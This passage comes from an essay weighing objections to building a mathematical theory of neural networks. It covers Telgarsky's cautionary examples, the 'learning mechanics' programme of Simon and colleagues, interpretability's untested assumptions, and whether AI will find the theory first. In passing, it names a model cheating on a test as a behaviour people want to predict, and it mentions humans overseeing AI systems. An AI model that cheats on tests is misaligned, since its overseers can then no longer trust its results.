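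In *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, a talk from the same year, Telgarsky used his own theorems as cautionary examples. In 2016 he proved that certain deep networks compute functions that shallow networks can't approximate unless they are exponentially larger. Eight years later, nobody had established whether removing just one layer could have such an effect, or whether any practical network was an example. A 2017 bound on how well networks generalise was still far too loose. He advised theorists who want to invent algorithms to accept that their mathematics is unlikely to have practical consequences. He named LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning a model by training small additions to its weight matrices, as a success without theory. His example of a success with theory was watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that people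 can identify it.

Theory's practical record has improved a little. µP, which came from a theory of infinitely wide networks, now saves engineers from tuning large models. Simon and colleagues also list theoretically motivated optimisers and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. They argue that progress should speed up because the field has grown, large models provide many new phenomena to explain, and experiments are cheap. They also point out that engineers built steam engines before physicists had thermodynamics. These are reasons why theory might do better in the future, but a theorist in 2016 would also have found them convincing.

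The larger flaw in the objection is that a theory can explain something without being useful to engineers. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues explains why small networks trained to add numbers learn waves, although nobody needs a neural network for addition. A poor record in practice is stronger evidence that theorists have studied the wrong questions, or worked too slowly, than that the questions have no answers.

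Telgarsky suggests a way for theorists to build on one another's results. Papers in his field make assumptions that are inconsistent with one another, and then play them down. Complexity theorists instead spent several decades building a large body of results on one clearly stated conjecture, that P differs from NP. He would like a conjecture of similar depth about training, which would state that for certain architectures and data, gradient descent stopped at the right moment reaches a solution with certain properties. Theorists could build on it before anyone had proved it. He did not specify the conditions or the properties, because choosing them is the hard part.

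### The level of behaviour

People mostly want to know what a model will do, for example whether it will give dangerous advice or cheat on a test. An equation for how the weights move on average seems too far removed from such questions to help answer them.

Simon and colleagues answer by dividing the study of networks into levels. Learning mechanics would be the physics, mechanistic interpretability the biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals the psychology. Each level should support the next, as physics helps biologists and biology helps psychologists. They concede that learning mechanics, their own level, is the farthest from behaviour. Their answer therefore depends on interpretability to connect learning mechanics to behaviour, and that connection is mostly missing, since nobody has explained a production model's overall behaviour.

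Theories of mechanism have predicted behaviour in a few narrow cases, which refutes the claim that they never can. The algebra of a single attention head predicts that a model which learns "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" will also be more likely to produce "keep in bay". We can also predict, from how induction heads work, where a model is likely to make mistakes when it copies scrambled text.

The objection applies to microscopic theories, not to mathematics in general. A scaling law, for example, relates a model's loss to the amount of data without describing individual neurons. Mathematics can describe behaviour directly, just as economists can model prices without a theory of the brain.

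Simon and colleagues describe a recent split among interpretability researchers between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full scientific explanation of how networks work, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that solve particular problems. A pragmatic researcher who wants a model to stop giving a certain kind of answer can look for components whose removal has that effect, and test the result. The hardness theorems matter little for this work, because a quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find and may be all the researcher needs.

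The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that it gives little reason to trust an intervention on new inputs. A circuit that works on every tested prompt can fail on others, and it is much harder to find one that works on all of them. An ambitious researcher wants to know why the intervention works, which would indicate when it will stop working. But this requires general claims about networks that nobody has yet justified. Simon and colleagues list four that interpretability researchers often take for granted:

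- Features correspond to directions in the space of a network's vectors.
- Each feature or circuit sits in a small part of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- Complicated computations consist of simpler parts.

Proponents of learning mechanics hope it will establish when each assumption holds. This is perhaps the most valuable thing the programme could contribute, because the assumptions may hold in some networks and fail in others, and researchers now have to find out case by case. The programme would first need a mathematical definition of a feature, which doesn't exist yet.

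The two camps also need different standards of success, because an intervention can work without a true explanation behind it, and a true explanation may not suggest any intervention. If a pragmatic method fixes a problem in one model, that is evidence about the problem but not about whether large models can be explained.

### Whether AI will do the work first

The last argument is that people who work on a theory of neural networks now may be wasting their time, because AI systems are becoming good at mathematics and may work one out first.

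Some evidence supports the first part. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Some systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But Olympiad problems are precisely stated and have known solutions, whereas someone developing a theory of neural networks must first decide what to prove.

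A correct proof would solve only part of the problem. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real transformer. If a proof assumes an infinitely wide network without MLPs, someone still has to establish whether its result holds for real transformers, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. That requires experiments on trained models and good judgement about what to leave out. AI systems may well become good at this too, but skill at writing proofs doesn't show that they are.

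Simon and colleagues give three replies. They argue that theory is already useful, so work done now will bring benefits soon. They also argue that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, at least for a while. Finally, they argue that people need a theory they can read themselves to oversee AI systems, unless they are willing to let the systems oversee one another. *Quick paper review* calls this response the weakest in the paper, largely because the reviewer probably disagrees about how useful the present work is.

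The second reply is a forecast for which they offer no evidence, and faster progress in AI makes the forecast less reliable. The third is stronger, but it shows only that people will need to understand the theory, not that they must discover it themselves. The original argument also doesn't count against mathematical explanation, because if an AI system found a good theory of large models, mathematics would still have explained them.
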